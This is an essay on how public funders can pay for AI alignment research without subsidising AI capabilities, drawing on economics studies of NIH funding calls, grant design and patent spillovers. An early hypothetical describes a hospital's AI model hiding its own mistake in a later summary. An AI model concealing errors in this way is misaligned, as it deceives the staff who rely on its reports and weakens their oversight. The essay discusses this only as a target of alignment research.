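# How public funders can target alignment research without subsidizing capabilities

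## What public funders are trying to target, and how to count a spillover

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. Governments have begun to pay for it. In Britain, the AI Security Institute, a directorate of the government's science department, runs a fund of more than £27 million for such research, with grants of up to £1 million and sometimes more. Because people mostly want AI systems to do what they ask, a method that makes a system follow their intentions more closely will often also make it more powerful or easier to sell. A government that funds alignment research can therefore end up subsidizing stronger systems.

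For example, a hospital might use an AI model to summarize patients' notes. An alignment researcher might look for cases where the model makes a mistake and then covers it up in a later summary, and might train the model to report the mistake instead.

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside an AI model and why it produces a given output. A modern model is a very large set of numbers adjusted by training. Nobody writes its rules by hand, so its makers can read every number and still not know why it gave a particular answer. An interpretability researcher at the hospital might search for a pattern of internal activity that appears when the model makes up a detail but not when it copies one from the notes.

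Capabilities are what an AI system can do, and how efficiently, regardless of its aims. Getting a model to process notes ten times as long, or to do the same job on half as many chips, is capability work.

Now suppose a team trains the model to check each sentence of its summary against the notes and correct what doesn't match. This improves alignment, because the model comes closer to doing what the staff intend. It also improves capabilities, because the model is more accurate and its developer can sell it for harder jobs. A funder can't split the grant between the two, because the same training produces both. The best-known real example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.

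Research of this sort is dual-use, meaning its results serve both the intended purpose and a harmful or unwanted one. What counts as unwanted depends on the funder. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funds interpretability research partly because it hopes companies and federal agencies will adopt AI faster as a result. An official there could count a more useful model as a success, while an official responsible only for safety would count the same model as a spillover. A spillover is a benefit of funded research that falls outside the funder's target or outside the funded team. A capability spillover is one from alignment or interpretability research that makes AI systems more capable or cheaper.

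### Ways of paying for research

Funders can choose how narrowly to specify a research topic. With an open grant, the researcher proposes the topic and reviewers judge the quality of the proposal. The Turing AI Fellowships come fairly close to this within AI. UKRI (2026), the UK's national research funder, chose 20 fellows whose topics include personalized medicine, clean energy and nuclear safety.

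A directed program is public research funding reserved for a topic the funder has chosen in advance. It usually starts with a solicitation, a document that invites proposals and states what is in and out of scope. A scope exclusion is a clause that rules out a kind of work. For instance, an alignment funder might refuse any proposal whose main product is a faster training method. The weakness of scope exclusions is that applicants write their proposals before they have results, and the hospital team above could truthfully describe its project without mentioning capabilities.

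Contracts let the funder influence researchers for longer. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow examined the military research contracts of the time, under which the government paid a contractor's costs plus a fixed fee, regardless of the results. Arrow granted that this led to abuses, but a contractor who performed badly could expect fewer contracts later, and payment by results would have put risks on inventors that they had few ways of passing on. The arrangement resembled hiring a doctor or a lawyer, who sells their best judgment and can't promise the outcome.

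Many funders now put milestones into such contracts. A milestone is a result due by a set date, and continued funding may depend on it. Arrow's paper also supports deciding in stages, because there is little reason to prefer one approach to another at the start of a line of research. It is better to begin with a wide variety of studies and drop the less promising ones as information comes in. The same reasoning applies to spillovers from alignment research. Reviewers often won't be able to tell from the proposals which projects will raise capabilities, but they may be able to tell a year later.

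Prizes pay only for success. In a comment printed with Arrow's paper, C. J. Hitch of the RAND Corporation described how the US Army Air Corps bought aircraft before the Second World War. It announced the characteristics it wanted, companies built prototypes at their own expense, and the winner got a production contract while the losers lost what they had spent. Once development costs reached hundreds of millions of dollars, the Air Force switched to choosing among drawings. Companies then promised too much, and the Air Force tended to prefer the more optimistic promise. An AI prize would raise the same problem of who can afford to enter, since experiments on large models are expensive and the companies that build them have the most computing power. A prize also leaves the method open, so if the target is a model that makes fewer false statements, a team may win by building a model that simply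 knows more.

Finally, a government can employ the researchers itself, as Britain does at the AI Security Institute. In-house staff can change direction without a new call for proposals, and the government has a say in what they publish, which it rarely has with a university grant. According to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026), the British government's October 2026 package included £120 million for the Institute's testing, research and technical standards, and £15 million for an AI challenge prize.

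### Three questions that people run together

The complaint that a program "subsidizes capabilities" can mean several things, and a funder needs different evidence for each. The funder may need to know whether researchers move to the topic, whether the work would not have happened without the funding, or whether the result also raises capabilities.

A university researcher who works on making language models cheaper to run might win an alignment grant, rewrite the first page of her proposal, and carry on as before. The program would then have paid for capability work labeled as alignment, and failed to move her into alignment research. Detecting this requires comparing her publications from before and after the grant, ideally alongside those of similar researchers who got no money.

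A grant may also lead a researcher to change her subject completely and take up an alignment project that an AI company was about to pay for. The world then has no more alignment research than it would have had without the grant. Additionality is the part of the funded work that would not have happened without the grant, and here it is zero. Economists use the term crowding out for public money that replaces spending others would have made anyway. Nobody can directly observe what would have happened without the grant, so any estimate of additionality depends on a comparison and is only as reliable as that comparison.

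The capability question is separate from both. She may move, do work that nobody else would have paid for, and produce a result that makes every developer's models cheaper. The grant would then succeed completely on the first two counts and still have a capability spillover. Critics of these programs tend to leave out the opposite effect, which is that capability research lost a researcher when she dropped her old subject. If her alignment work has a small capability spillover and her old work had a large one, the grant has slowed capabilities down.

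Additionality is harder to judge when a program has both public and private backers. The backers of the AI Security Institute's fund include government bodies in Canada and Australia, philanthropies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. This list doesn't show whether the public money drew in company money that would otherwise have gone to something else, or whether the companies would have paid for many of the same projects anyway. In that case, the public money freed part of their budgets for other things, including capabilities.

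### Why results do not stay where the funder put them

All of this matters more because a result doesn't stay with the team that produced it. Richard Nelson's "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" (1959) and Arrow's 1962 paper, both early works in the economics of research, explain why.

Arrow treated research as the production of information, a commodity that costs little to pass on and that one person can use without leaving less for others. Information is also hard to keep private, because a buyer can reproduce it at almost no cost, using it reveals at least part of it, and employees take what they know with them when they change jobs. Economists call something with these properties a public good. Dalrymple (2003), in *Scientific Knowledge as a Global Public Good*, called scientific knowledge in its pure form a classic example, while noting that some forces limit how freely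 it spreads.

Arrow gave the example of a metal found, through elaborate tests, to resist high heat. Everyone who uses the metal for that purpose is using the discovery. So is an inventor who hears of it and tests chemically related metals, and so is anyone who benefits from what that inventor finds. A patent law that collected a fee for each of these uses would be impossibly complicated. Companies therefore invest less in research than would be best for society, and the gap is widest for basic research, whose results are useful mainly for further research. Arrow concluded that governments or other bodies not run for profit would have to pay for it.

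Publication removes most of the remaining barriers. Looking back on both papers in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) stood by his 1959 argument that basic research generally belongs in universities and public laboratories, because people there are much more used to making their findings public. But he corrected his 1959 assumption that nobody could patent the findings of basic science, as the courts had since allowed many such patents. So some barriers exist, though Nelson thought them bad for science.

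An ordinary science funder's whole purpose is to produce findings that spread beyond the researchers it funds. An alignment funder wants its findings to spread too, up to a point, since a technique for catching deceptive behavior does the most good if every developer uses it. But a paper that explains how to catch the behavior may also explain how to build a better product, and the funder can't stop readers from using it for that.

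Two of Nelson's later observations suggest that alignment and interpretability are especially prone to capability spillover. The first is that most modern science, including university science, is in fields that people pursue with practical problems in mind, and he counted computer science among them. When two surveys asked industrial research managers which academic fields had helped them most, they mostly named fields of this kind. The second is that some technologies work before anyone understands them, and when scientists succeed in explaining one, ways to improve it become much easier to see. For example, Shockley's team at Bell Laboratories built a semiconductor amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted, and Shockley's attempt to explain it led to new theory and a Nobel Prize. Interpretability is an attempt at this kind of explanation, so on this account some capability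 spillover from it would be normal.

Knowledge also spreads through the people a grant trains. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a National Academies study of US government support for computing research, puts less weight on spin-off products than on how open research guides companies' own projects and how federal money helps educate scientists and engineers. A doctoral student on an alignment grant learns to train and analyze large models and may then go to work for a company that builds them, a spillover that counts of papers or patents would miss.

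### Counting spillovers: an invented example

In a hypothetical program, a government pays for 20 alignment projects. Twelve are additional, and the other eight would have gone ahead with other funding. Five of the 20 projects, including three of the additional ones, each produce a result that makes AI systems more capable. Industry would have found two of the three results from the additional projects within six months anyway.

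| What the funder counts | Results | Share of the 20 projects |
|---|---|---|
| Gross spillovers: every capability result from a funded project | 5 | 25% |
| Attributable spillovers: capability results from additional projects only | 3 | 15% |
| Lasting spillovers: attributable results that industry would not have found within six months | 1 | 5% |

A critic can correctly say that a quarter of the 20 projects helped capabilities, and a defender can correctly say that the program made a lasting difference to capabilities in one of them. They disagree only about which row to use. The gross figure of five is the wrong measure of what the program changed, because two of those five results would have existed without it.

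But a defender who counts only the spillovers the program caused must count the alignment results the same way. If 8 of the 20 projects would have happened anyway, the defender can credit the program with the alignment results of at most 12, and industry might soon have reached some of those results as well.

Even the bottom row is a crude measure, because it counts every result equally. A rough measure of the total effect is the sum of g × m over the attributable results, where g is the percentage by which a result cuts the cost of training a model of a given ability, and m is the number of months by which the program brought the result forward. Suppose the two results that industry was about to find each cut costs by 10 percent and arrived six months early. They score 60 each, or 120 together. If the lasting result cuts costs by only 1 percent, but nobody else would have found it for five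 years, it scores 1 × 60 = 60. By this measure, the two results that the bottom row leaves out have twice the total effect of the one it keeps.

If the lasting result instead cut costs by 30 percent, it would score 1,800, or 15 times as much as the other two combined. We can therefore conclude little from a spillover rate alone. A second program with one capability result in 20 projects would have a gross rate of 5 percent, one-fifth of the first program's. But if that one result cut costs by 30 percent, and the first program's five results cut them by 1 percent each, the second program would have helped developers about six times as much.

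For real programs, g and m have to be guessed, because both depend on what would have happened without the grant, and larger results are harder to predict. Nelson came to think that economists, himself included, had been wrong to treat the uncertainty of research as a set of outcomes with known odds, since in many cases the people involved had not even imagined what then happened. A funder can learn about small spillovers from a long record of them, but that record is weak evidence about the chance of a big one.

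### Is public money too small to matter?

One could avoid counting spillovers by arguing that public alignment programs are so small compared with private spending on AI that their effect on capabilities must be negligible, whatever the spillover rate.

Large technology companies' capital spending is far greater than public funding for AI safety. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, put the combined 2026 capital spending plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, at as much as $828 billion. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*, left out SpaceX and put the other four at more than $720 billion, nearly three times the level of two years earlier. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports £120 million ($161 million) in new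 money for Britain's AI Security Institute. The five companies' total is about 5,000 times that amount and roughly 23,000 times the £27 million alignment fund.

This comparison makes the argument look somewhat stronger than it is, because capital spending pays for data centers, chips and other infrastructure, much of which will serve customers rather than run research experiments, while the Institute's money also covers testing and standards. A single AI developer's spending is a closer but still imperfect comparison. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $49 million a day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The Institute's £120 million would have covered a little over three days.

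Public alignment funding therefore adds very little to the money available for capability work. The objection to measuring spillovers in cash is that ideas matter out of proportion to the budgets behind them. Arrow saw plenty of reason to suppose that individual talent matters much more to invention than the firm does, and he described existing information as the major input apart from that talent. The Mises Institute's *Science, Technology, and Government* notes that a university scientist invented the cyclotron, using simple equipment in its early stages, that a general practitioner invented insulin in a borrowed university laboratory, and that penicillin also began in a university laboratory.

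That evidence is thin. Arrow gave no data for his remark about talent, which he offered as a reason to let governments contract with individuals. The Mises Institute campaigns for free markets, and its list includes only successes, with no count of the cheap projects that failed. None of the cases involves a technology in which testing an idea at full scale can require a data center. The British government does seem to believe some version of the reply, at least for its own AI laboratories. Computer Weekly's *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost* (2026) described the grant as a recognition that the country can't compete with big technology companies on cash and computing power alone. If the government believes £60 million of university research can advance AI, it would be odd for it to deny that £27 million of university alignment research can too.

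Public grants can matter even when private spending is far larger. Anyone can use a published idea for free, so its effect depends much more on how much its users spend than on the funder's budget. Suppose an alignment grant led to a method that let the five companies do the same work with 0.1 percent less equipment. On spending of $828 billion, that would save them $828 million, about five times the British institute's new funding.

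Large private budgets also have an opposite effect, because they pay for many researchers who are looking for the same savings. The companies would probably have found a method worth $828 million to them before long. In the terms of the invented program, private money raises g and lowers m. Which effect is larger will differ from project to project, and comparing budgets isn't enough to tell.

According to Arrow's analysis, companies search hardest for results whose value they can keep, such as a cheaper way to run their own models. If publicly funded research happens to produce one of those results, it has probably arrived only a few months early. Companies neglect basic work whose benefits go mostly to others. That neglect is the best reason for a government to fund basic alignment and interpretability research, since the work likely wouldn't be done otherwise. It also means that if such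 work raises capabilities, companies were less likely to have found the same result soon anyway.

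## Natural experiments on whether money changes what scientists study

It's hard to tell whether public money moves scientists to a new topic, because governments often fund topics that scientists are already becoming interested in. Large programs also leave little to compare them with. *The Direction of Biomedical Science* (Myers, 2016) gives the example of President Obama's BRAIN Initiative, which involved six federal agencies and more than twenty other organizations, with goals ranging from Alzheimer's disease to traumatic brain injury. It is unclear which fields the initiative affected, or how they would have developed without it.

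Economists therefore look for natural experiments, in which some event changes the funding for certain scientists or topics but not for similar ones. Much of the best evidence comes from Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, who studied how biomedical scientists responded to targeted calls for proposals from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in *The Elasticity of Science* (2020). Elasticity here means how much scientists will change what they study for a given amount of money.

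### How the NIH asks for research on a topic

A scientist who wants NIH money can enter an open competition, which accepts almost any kind of health research, or answer a request for applications, which describes a topic, sets money aside for it and has its own panel of reviewers. Such a request works much like the solicitation for an alignment program. Scientists who answer one could have stayed with their usual subject and entered the open competition, so their choices are evidence of how hard it is for them to change direction.

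The NIH doesn't pick these topics at random, which complicates any estimate. According to the online appendix to *The Elasticity of Science*, NIH staff told Myers that some calls start with Congress, which asks for research on particular diseases, while others come from the agency's wish to fill gaps where it had no active grants. Thomas Insel, then director of the National Institute of Mental Health, wrote that the institute used calls partly to "open up fields that have been relatively neglected," and a government could give the same reason for funding alignment.

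Funding calls can also be much broader than the request that prompted them. After the Zika outbreak of 2016–17, Congress asked for research on the virus, and the NIH included a Zika vaccine in a call that also covered many drug-resistant bacteria and emerging viruses.

### Measuring how far a scientist would have to move

Myers compared the stated objectives of each call with the abstracts of each scientist's earlier publications. The comparison used an algorithm that Lin and Wilbur published in 2007 for finding related articles in PubMed, a database of medical papers. It scores the similarity of two documents, a and b, as follows:

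Sim(a, b) = Σ w(j, a) × w(j, b), where w(j, x) = λ(j, x) × √(1 / f(j))

The sum runs over every topic j. λ(j, x) depends on how many times topic j appears in document x, and f(j) is how common the topic is across all documents. Each shared topic contributes two weights, one per document, and their square roots multiply to 1/f(j). If one topic is 100 times rarer than another, sharing it adds 100 times as much to the score, other things being equal. By this measure, two abstracts that both mention dengue fever are therefore much more alike than two that both mention patients.

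Myers reports differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the scores typically vary. One standard deviation is a small step in practice, and every project in the appendix's example is still virology. The example is a team that has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. An average next project would be something like a DNA vaccine against simian immunodeficiency virus, tested in the same species. A project one standard deviation closer than that to the team's old work might test a dengue vaccine, also in rhesus monkeys. A project one standard deviation farther than average might develop a new method for monitoring genetic changes in viruses.

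Applicants don't have to match a call exactly, so Myers used their proposals to measure how far they had moved from their old work. Scientists who never applied had written no proposal, so he had to estimate how far they would have had to move. He based the estimate on the applicants, among whom the similarity between old work and the call strongly predicted the similarity between old work and the proposal.

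### What applications reveal about the cost of switching

If scientists could change topic without difficulty, they would apply wherever the expected award, meaning the size of an award times the chance of winning one, was higher. Applications to a call with better prospects than the open competition would rise until the expected award was the same in both. If the call's expected award is still higher after everyone has chosen where to apply, something must be keeping scientists out, and the size of the gap measures that barrier in money.

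Myers applied this reasoning to individual scientists and calls with a model of who applies:

chance of applying = F(similarity) + G(money) + δ × (expected rivals) + γ × (other features of the call) + an unexplained part

F is the contribution of similarity, and G is the contribution of the money the NIH set aside. A scientist who needs a lot of extra money to make up for a small loss of similarity has a high switching cost. Dividing the effect of money by the effect of similarity gives the elasticity.

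The model includes a term for rivals because a large amount of funding attracts competitors, which makes a call less attractive to each scientist. Myers could count the scientists who applied, but not how many rivals each had expected. The model therefore estimates expected competition by predicting each scientist's chance of applying from their similarity to the call and the call's features, then adding up the predictions for everyone else. This works only if one scientist's similarity to a call affects other scientists solely by making that scientist more likely to compete. The assumption fails if people with similar interests persuade each other to apply, though applicants who spoke to Myers gave no sign of this.

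The data cover about 20 million pairings of a scientist with a call, and the scientist applied in about 1 in 1,800 of them. Similarity mattered far more than money. In the appendix's checks that account for competition, one extra standard deviation of similarity raised the chance of applying by the same amount as three to six extra standard deviations of money, depending on how Myers measured similarity. The effect of similarity is concentrated among the closest matches. *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a summary from the article's publisher, the American Economic Association, puts the effect of being in the top percentile of similarity at roughly 100 times that of being at the 80th percentile.

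The main result is that scientists would need a fourfold increase in expected grant funding to change direction by one standard deviation. The virologists above, for example, would be indifferent between staying with a dengue vaccine and working on simian immunodeficiency virus for four times the expected funding. Because the estimate concerns expected funding, a funder could in principle offer better odds of winning a grant instead of bigger grants.

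The 2018 draft's abstract, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution posted as *The elasticity of science* (2018), also puts the price of one standard deviation at an extra $1 million per year. If an extra $1 million amounts to a fourfold increase, the starting point is about $333,000, roughly in line with the average first-year award of $399,000 in one of the published appendix's samples. The dollar figure comes from the draft, so the fourfold increase, which remains in the published version, is safer to quote.

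Neither number comes from an experiment in which the NIH varied the money at random. The amount is the same for everyone who considers a given call, so Myers had to compare different calls with each other. If the NIH puts more money into topics that scientists dislike, the estimates will understate the effect of money and overstate the cost of switching. The staff's habit of filling gaps suggests a bias in this direction. Requests from Congress may create the opposite bias, because they are influenced by disease groups, whose lobbying tends to follow scientific opportunity as well as the burden of disease.

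NIH awards from calls were about 8 percent larger than open awards in the same research area and year, and 12 to 22 percent larger when Myers compared awards to the same scientist. If the fourfold estimate is even roughly right, premiums so far below it could only have attracted scientists who were already close to the topic.

This complicates claims of additionality. A funder whose call attracts many good applications may conclude that it has changed what the field studies, when most applicants barely had to change their research. Some might have done similar work with an open grant.

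### Whether calls increase the amount of work on a topic

Myers's 2017 dissertation tested whether topics named in calls end up with more research, which applicant counts can't show. It used a difference-in-differences study of about 900 calls, taking the change in activity on the topics they named and subtracting the change over the same period on topics that no call named. This removes anything that affected both groups, such as a rise in the whole NIH budget. Targeted topics gained roughly 10 percent more research, and the calls yielded more publications per dollar.

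The appendix to the 2020 article explains how to set up such a comparison. The National Library of Medicine labels medical documents with terms from a fixed hierarchy of subjects, and software can apply the same labels to the text of a call. Myers kept only scientific terms that had appeared in at least one NIH application, so that every topic was one applicants might plausibly choose. Myers also left out terms that had appeared in more than one call, because a second call would blur the effect of the first. The analysis accounted for each term's breadth, since "neoplasms" covers far more work than one rare leukemia.

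The labels are imperfect. For a call about new technologies for studying microbes in the human body, the software returned the relevant labels "metagenomics" and "microbiota," but also "goals," "bias" and "industrial development." Such errors put irrelevant topics in the targeted group, which would tend to make calls look less effective than they were.

The design can't rule out that the NIH chose topics that were about to grow anyway. Researchers usually check whether the two groups were growing at the same rate before the calls, but that doesn't help if agency staff knew about a coming breakthrough. The labels also can't show whether a scientist changed topics or only redescribed existing work to fit a call.

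Comparing a targeted topic with an untargeted one can also overstate the effect of funding if scientists move from one to the other. Suppose two topics each produce 100 papers a year, and a funding call for one of them draws five papers' worth of effort from the other. The targeted topic now has 105 papers and the other has 95, a gap of about 10 percent, even though the targeted topic grew by only 5 percent and the total hasn't changed. That result would disappoint an NIH official who wanted more medical research overall, but it might please an alignment funder if the topic that shrank was capabilities.

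In the 2018 draft, Myers concluded that the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research were about the same in terms of publications per dollar. In the published article, Myers found that more productive scientists pursue targeted grants, and that this may more than offset the extra cost. Applicants to targeted calls had published about as much beforehand as applicants for open grants (17.3 papers as first or last author, against 17.5) and published somewhat more afterwards (10.3 against 9.0), though those averages include people who didn't win. Myers found no clear difference between the two kinds of grant in how much winning raised the standing of the journals that applicants published in.

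*How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* (Dinerstein 2019), a physician's summary of the 2018 draft, reports that grants awarded through funding calls raised publications by 16 to 24 percent, but that many researchers went back to their main interests when the money ran out. The draft suggested that lasting changes would probably take much larger and more sustained investment. If the same is true of alignment, a three-year program might produce three years of work but few permanent alignment researchers.

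### When the money goes into pay

Myers studied scientists choosing among topics, while other economists have asked whether there are enough scientists. Scientific training takes many years, so a government that suddenly spends more on a field can't quickly get more people into it, and the money may instead raise the pay of those already there.

Austan Goolsbee studied the large increases in US federal research spending of the early 1980s in a 1998 paper. According to Myers's 2016 review, each 10 percent increase in spending was associated with a 4 to 5 percent rise in the wages of scientists who specialized in the targeted areas. At that rate, if a program spent its whole budget on salaries, a 10 percent increase would buy only about 5 or 6 percent more work.

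The result is disputed. Bound and colleagues (2009) looked for the same wage response in newer, more detailed data on university scientists' earnings and didn't find it. They argued that pay for all college graduates rose along with science funding during the years Goolsbee studied, and that he couldn't separate the two with his data. The newer data don't quite settle the matter because they cover only academics, whose salaries may respond less than those in industry.

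Sudden funding increases cause a different problem when they end. Congress doubled the NIH's budget over six years from 1998. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) warned that such growth can draw people into a field who can't find steady support once the budget falls, and suggested that funders offer them bridging grants. A new alignment program that grew quickly and then lost its political backing would put its doctoral students in the same position, though they could probably find work at an AI company.

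### Taking money away from a topic

In 2001, President Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) used this as a natural experiment, comparing publications on these cells by scientists in the US and abroad before and after the change. Comparing countries accounts for worldwide trends in the field, and comparing publications within the US accounts for changes that affected all American science. According to Myers's review, US scientists fell 30 to 40 percent behind their foreign counterparts but later recovered, largely by collaborating with researchers abroad.

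This is some of the clearest evidence that funding rules can change what scientists study. The policy had a definite date and affected an easily identified kind of research, so the three economists had a better comparison than most studies of science policy have. The result is also relevant to scope exclusions, which also withhold money from a kind of work without forbidding it. Even a national restriction delayed American stem cell research more than it stopped it, because scientists found a way around it. An alignment funder controls a much smaller share of the money in its field, so researchers who want to do capability work can get paid for it elsewhere. Excluding that work may keep the funder's own grants on topic, but it probably won't reduce the total amount of capability research by much.

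### Bigger and longer grants

A funder that can't cheaply change who works on a topic might hope to change how researchers work, for instance by giving them enough time to try something unfamiliar. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, tested this by surveying professors at about 150 of the largest US research universities and colleges. They asked each professor how a hypothetical grant of random size and length would change their research. The options included taking on riskier projects, working faster, expanding current projects and pursuing projects less related to their current work. An experiment with real grants would have been too expensive, since the median grant at these institutions is $300,000 over three years.

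Longer grants made professors less inclined to hurry, and made those with tenure, but not others, more willing to take risks. Larger grants encouraged professors to expand their existing work, while smaller grants were more likely to lead them to explore. All of these effects were small. A realistic change of 15 to 30 percent in a grant's size or length moved the share of professors choosing a given strategy by one or two percentage points.

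In a second exercise, Myers and Tham asked how much money professors would give up for a longer grant. They assumed that a grant's value to a researcher is A^γ × D^(1−γ), where A is the amount and D is the duration, and estimated γ at about 0.8. A 1 percent increase in money is then worth about four times (0.8/0.2) as much as a 1 percent increase in duration, and an extra year is worth about a quarter of the grant's annual funding. The average professor would give up about $50,000 for an extra year, which under this formula corresponds to a grant that pays $200,000 a year.

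Myers and Tham concluded that a grant's design affects who applies more than it affects what the winners do. That fits the NIH results, in which a call mostly attracted people already suited to it. But the survey's imaginary grants did not restrict topic, so the survey provides little evidence about programs that require a particular kind of work. People may also mispredict their own behavior. Azoulay and colleagues (2011) studied real grants from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a medical research charity, which are larger, longer and less restrictive than the NIH's. The recipients were more likely than comparable NIH grantees to change direction, though it is unclear which feature of the grants was responsible.

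### What carries over to alignment research

Machine learning researchers may find it easier to change topics than the biologists did. A person who trains language models to write better code already knows most of the methods needed to train them to admit mistakes, and can do both on the same computers. A biologist who changes topics may need new laboratory equipment, and a single piece often costs more than $100,000. If equipment explained most of the cost of switching, Myers's estimate would be much too high for AI.

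Equipment is probably only part of what makes changing topics difficult. Gautheron (2023) used the abstracts and authorship of papers to study how 2,195 high-energy physicists changed topics between 2000 and 2019, and found that the effort of learning a new area shaped where they went. It also found that physicists with more diverse professional contacts changed more, that those in more powerful positions changed less, and that contacts mattered most for moves between distant areas. Alignment research also has its own literature and open problems, which a newcomer has to learn. So there is evidence from two sciences that changing topics is difficult, but the idea that it is easier in machine learning is so far only a plausible argument.

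A funder could test this by scoring how similar its solicitation is to the publications of machine learning researchers, as Myers did with NIH calls. But the algorithm could rate a paper on making language models more persuasive as close to a call for research on making them less deceptive, because the two would share a lot of uncommon vocabulary even though their aims are nearly opposite. The score measures whether a researcher has the background for a topic, but not whether they want to work on it. Researchers whose work is close enough to alignment to switch easily can also return to capabilities just as easily after the grant.

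The fourfold estimate can at least help a funder think about whom to pay. Suppose £4 million would fund either 16 researchers who already work close to alignment, at £250,000 each, or 4 who would have to move by one standard deviation, at £1 million each. Suppose also that all would do equally useful work, and that none of the 4 would have moved without the grant. Funding the 16 is then the better choice if more than 4 of them, or 25 percent, would not have done the work anyway. If funding a machine learning researcher to move costs only twice as much as funding one who already works close to alignment, the same money would pay for 8 to move, and the threshold rises to 50 percent. This comparison leaves out the capability work that the movers would give up, which could make funding them the better choice.

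Competition from industry is a stronger reason to doubt that the NIH results carry over. Myers treated the value of a scientist's alternatives as fixed, and the main alternative was another NIH grant. A machine learning researcher may instead be choosing between a public grant and a job at an AI company, which can offer a higher salary and far more computing power. Grants are unlikely to match that for the people companies most want to hire. The funder would then attract researchers who prefer universities or care about alignment for its own sake. A larger grant might attract few others, especially if they can't take any of it as salary.

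Goolsbee's result would also apply differently in AI. In the 1980s, the worry was that federal spending drove up scientists' pay. Private spending on AI is so much larger than public spending that companies largely set salaries, and a public funder has to match them. The exception might be a small specialty such as interpretability, where so few people have the skills that a few large grants could plausibly raise pay. That would make the same people more expensive for companies too, but some of the public money would buy no additional research.

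None of the studies above measured what AI companies pay, or how many researchers turn down public grants because of it. A funder could collect some of this data by asking applicants what they would do without the grant, and checking two years later what the rejected applicants did.

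## Tracing grants to patents: how much work ends up outside its target

Even when a scientist works on a funder's chosen topic, the results may be used for something else. The US Department of Energy pioneered lithium-iron batteries in the 1970s, and today's vertical farms build on methods that NASA developed in the 1990s for growing plants in space. The economist Dyevre (2024) mentions both cases but says that many people consider such stories cherry-picked. Other economists have traced thousands of grants to later patents to find out how common such cases are.

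A patent gives its owner the sole right to an invention for a limited time. It also lists earlier work, including scientific papers, to help an examiner judge whether the invention is new. Those lists make it possible to trace a company's invention back to the research behind it.

### From an NIH grant to a company's patent

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, traced 153,076 grants that the NIH awarded between 1980 and 2005. Scientists name their grants in their papers, and PubMed records these acknowledgments. The economists used these records to list the papers that each grant had supported, then searched company patents for citations to them. If a heart stent patent cites a paper supported by a diabetes grant, the method links the stent to diabetes research, even if the patent appears many years later. By 2012, 43 percent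 of the grants had produced a paper that a patent cited.

A patent's citation to a paper is decent but imperfect evidence that the company used the research. Patent examiners add many of the citations to other patents, while citations to papers more often come from the applicants. But applicants sometimes cite a paper for legal reasons when it contributed little to the invention. The method also misses companies that learned of a result at a conference or by hiring the student who found it.

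Patents cite 14 papers on average, so the economists split the credit for each patent equally among the research areas it drew on. Giving every area full credit would have raised one of their estimates from 2.5 patents per $10 million to 18.4, but that would assume each invention depended on every paper its patent cited.

Citations can't show whether a patent would have existed without the grant, because the company might have paid for the research itself. Azoulay and colleagues therefore also counted all company patents in the same area of research, whether or not they cited NIH-funded work. They found papers similar to the funded ones with PubMed's related-articles tool, which Myers also used to measure how far scientists had moved, and counted the patents that cited any of those papers. If public money only replaces private money, this total shouldn't rise.

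### Luck near the funding cutoff

As with the funding calls that Myers studied, the NIH may have chosen areas that were about to grow anyway. After the leukemia drug Gleevec succeeded, for example, both the NIH and drug companies had reason to put more money into research on cell signaling, the field that had led to the drug. The economists therefore needed funding differences that came from luck.

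At the NIH, a committee of experts in one field, such as cell signaling, ranks applications that concern many different diseases. Each NIH institute, such as the National Cancer Institute, then gathers the applications on its own disease from all the committees and funds them in order of their committee ranks until its money runs out. Whether an application lands just above or below the cutoff depends partly on which other applications its committee happened to review.

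The article gives a simplified example with the ten cancer applications closest to the cutoff, each asking for $2 million. Five concern cell signaling and five concern tumor physiology, and the two groups have the same average scores. There is money for five applications, so each group can expect 2.5 grants, or $5 million. Cell signaling actually gets two grants and tumor physiology gets three, so tumor physiology receives a windfall of $1 million and cell signaling falls $1 million short.

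Azoulay and colleagues calculated such windfalls for 14,085 research areas, each a combination of one disease, one field of science and one year. They used the 25 applications on either side of each institute's cutoff. An area's windfall in one year didn't predict its funding in the next, as it should have if windfalls had gone to fields that reviewers were excited about.

An extra $10 million for a research area led to 2.7 more company patents, or about one for every two to three grants. An earlier working paper by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015) put the figure at 2.3. Both estimates are imprecise, and the published standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about zero to 5.3. A comparison that doesn't use the windfalls gives 3.6 patents with a narrower interval, but it is more open to bias if the NIH had backed likely winners. That comparison makes it improbable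 that public money merely crowded out private research, which the windfall estimate alone can't quite rule out.

Most of these patents probably matter little. The same $10 million produced about 0.08 patents on drugs that reached the last stage of clinical trials or were approved, about 3 percent of the total.

### Patents for other diseases

When Azoulay and colleagues split the patents by disease, the extra $10 million yielded 1.4 patents for the disease the money was meant for and 2.2 for other diseases. Without the windfalls, the figures were 2.7 and 2.3. They concluded that at least half of the patents fell outside the target disease. One reason is that much NIH-funded research is relevant to many diseases. For example, the National Cancer Institute might fund a study of cell division in frog embryos that also helps explain how tissue regenerates.

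"Half" is a rough figure. The two windfall estimates add up to 3.6 rather than 2.7, so they are more useful as a ratio than as parts of a total. Their confidence intervals also overlap so much that the true split could favor the target disease.

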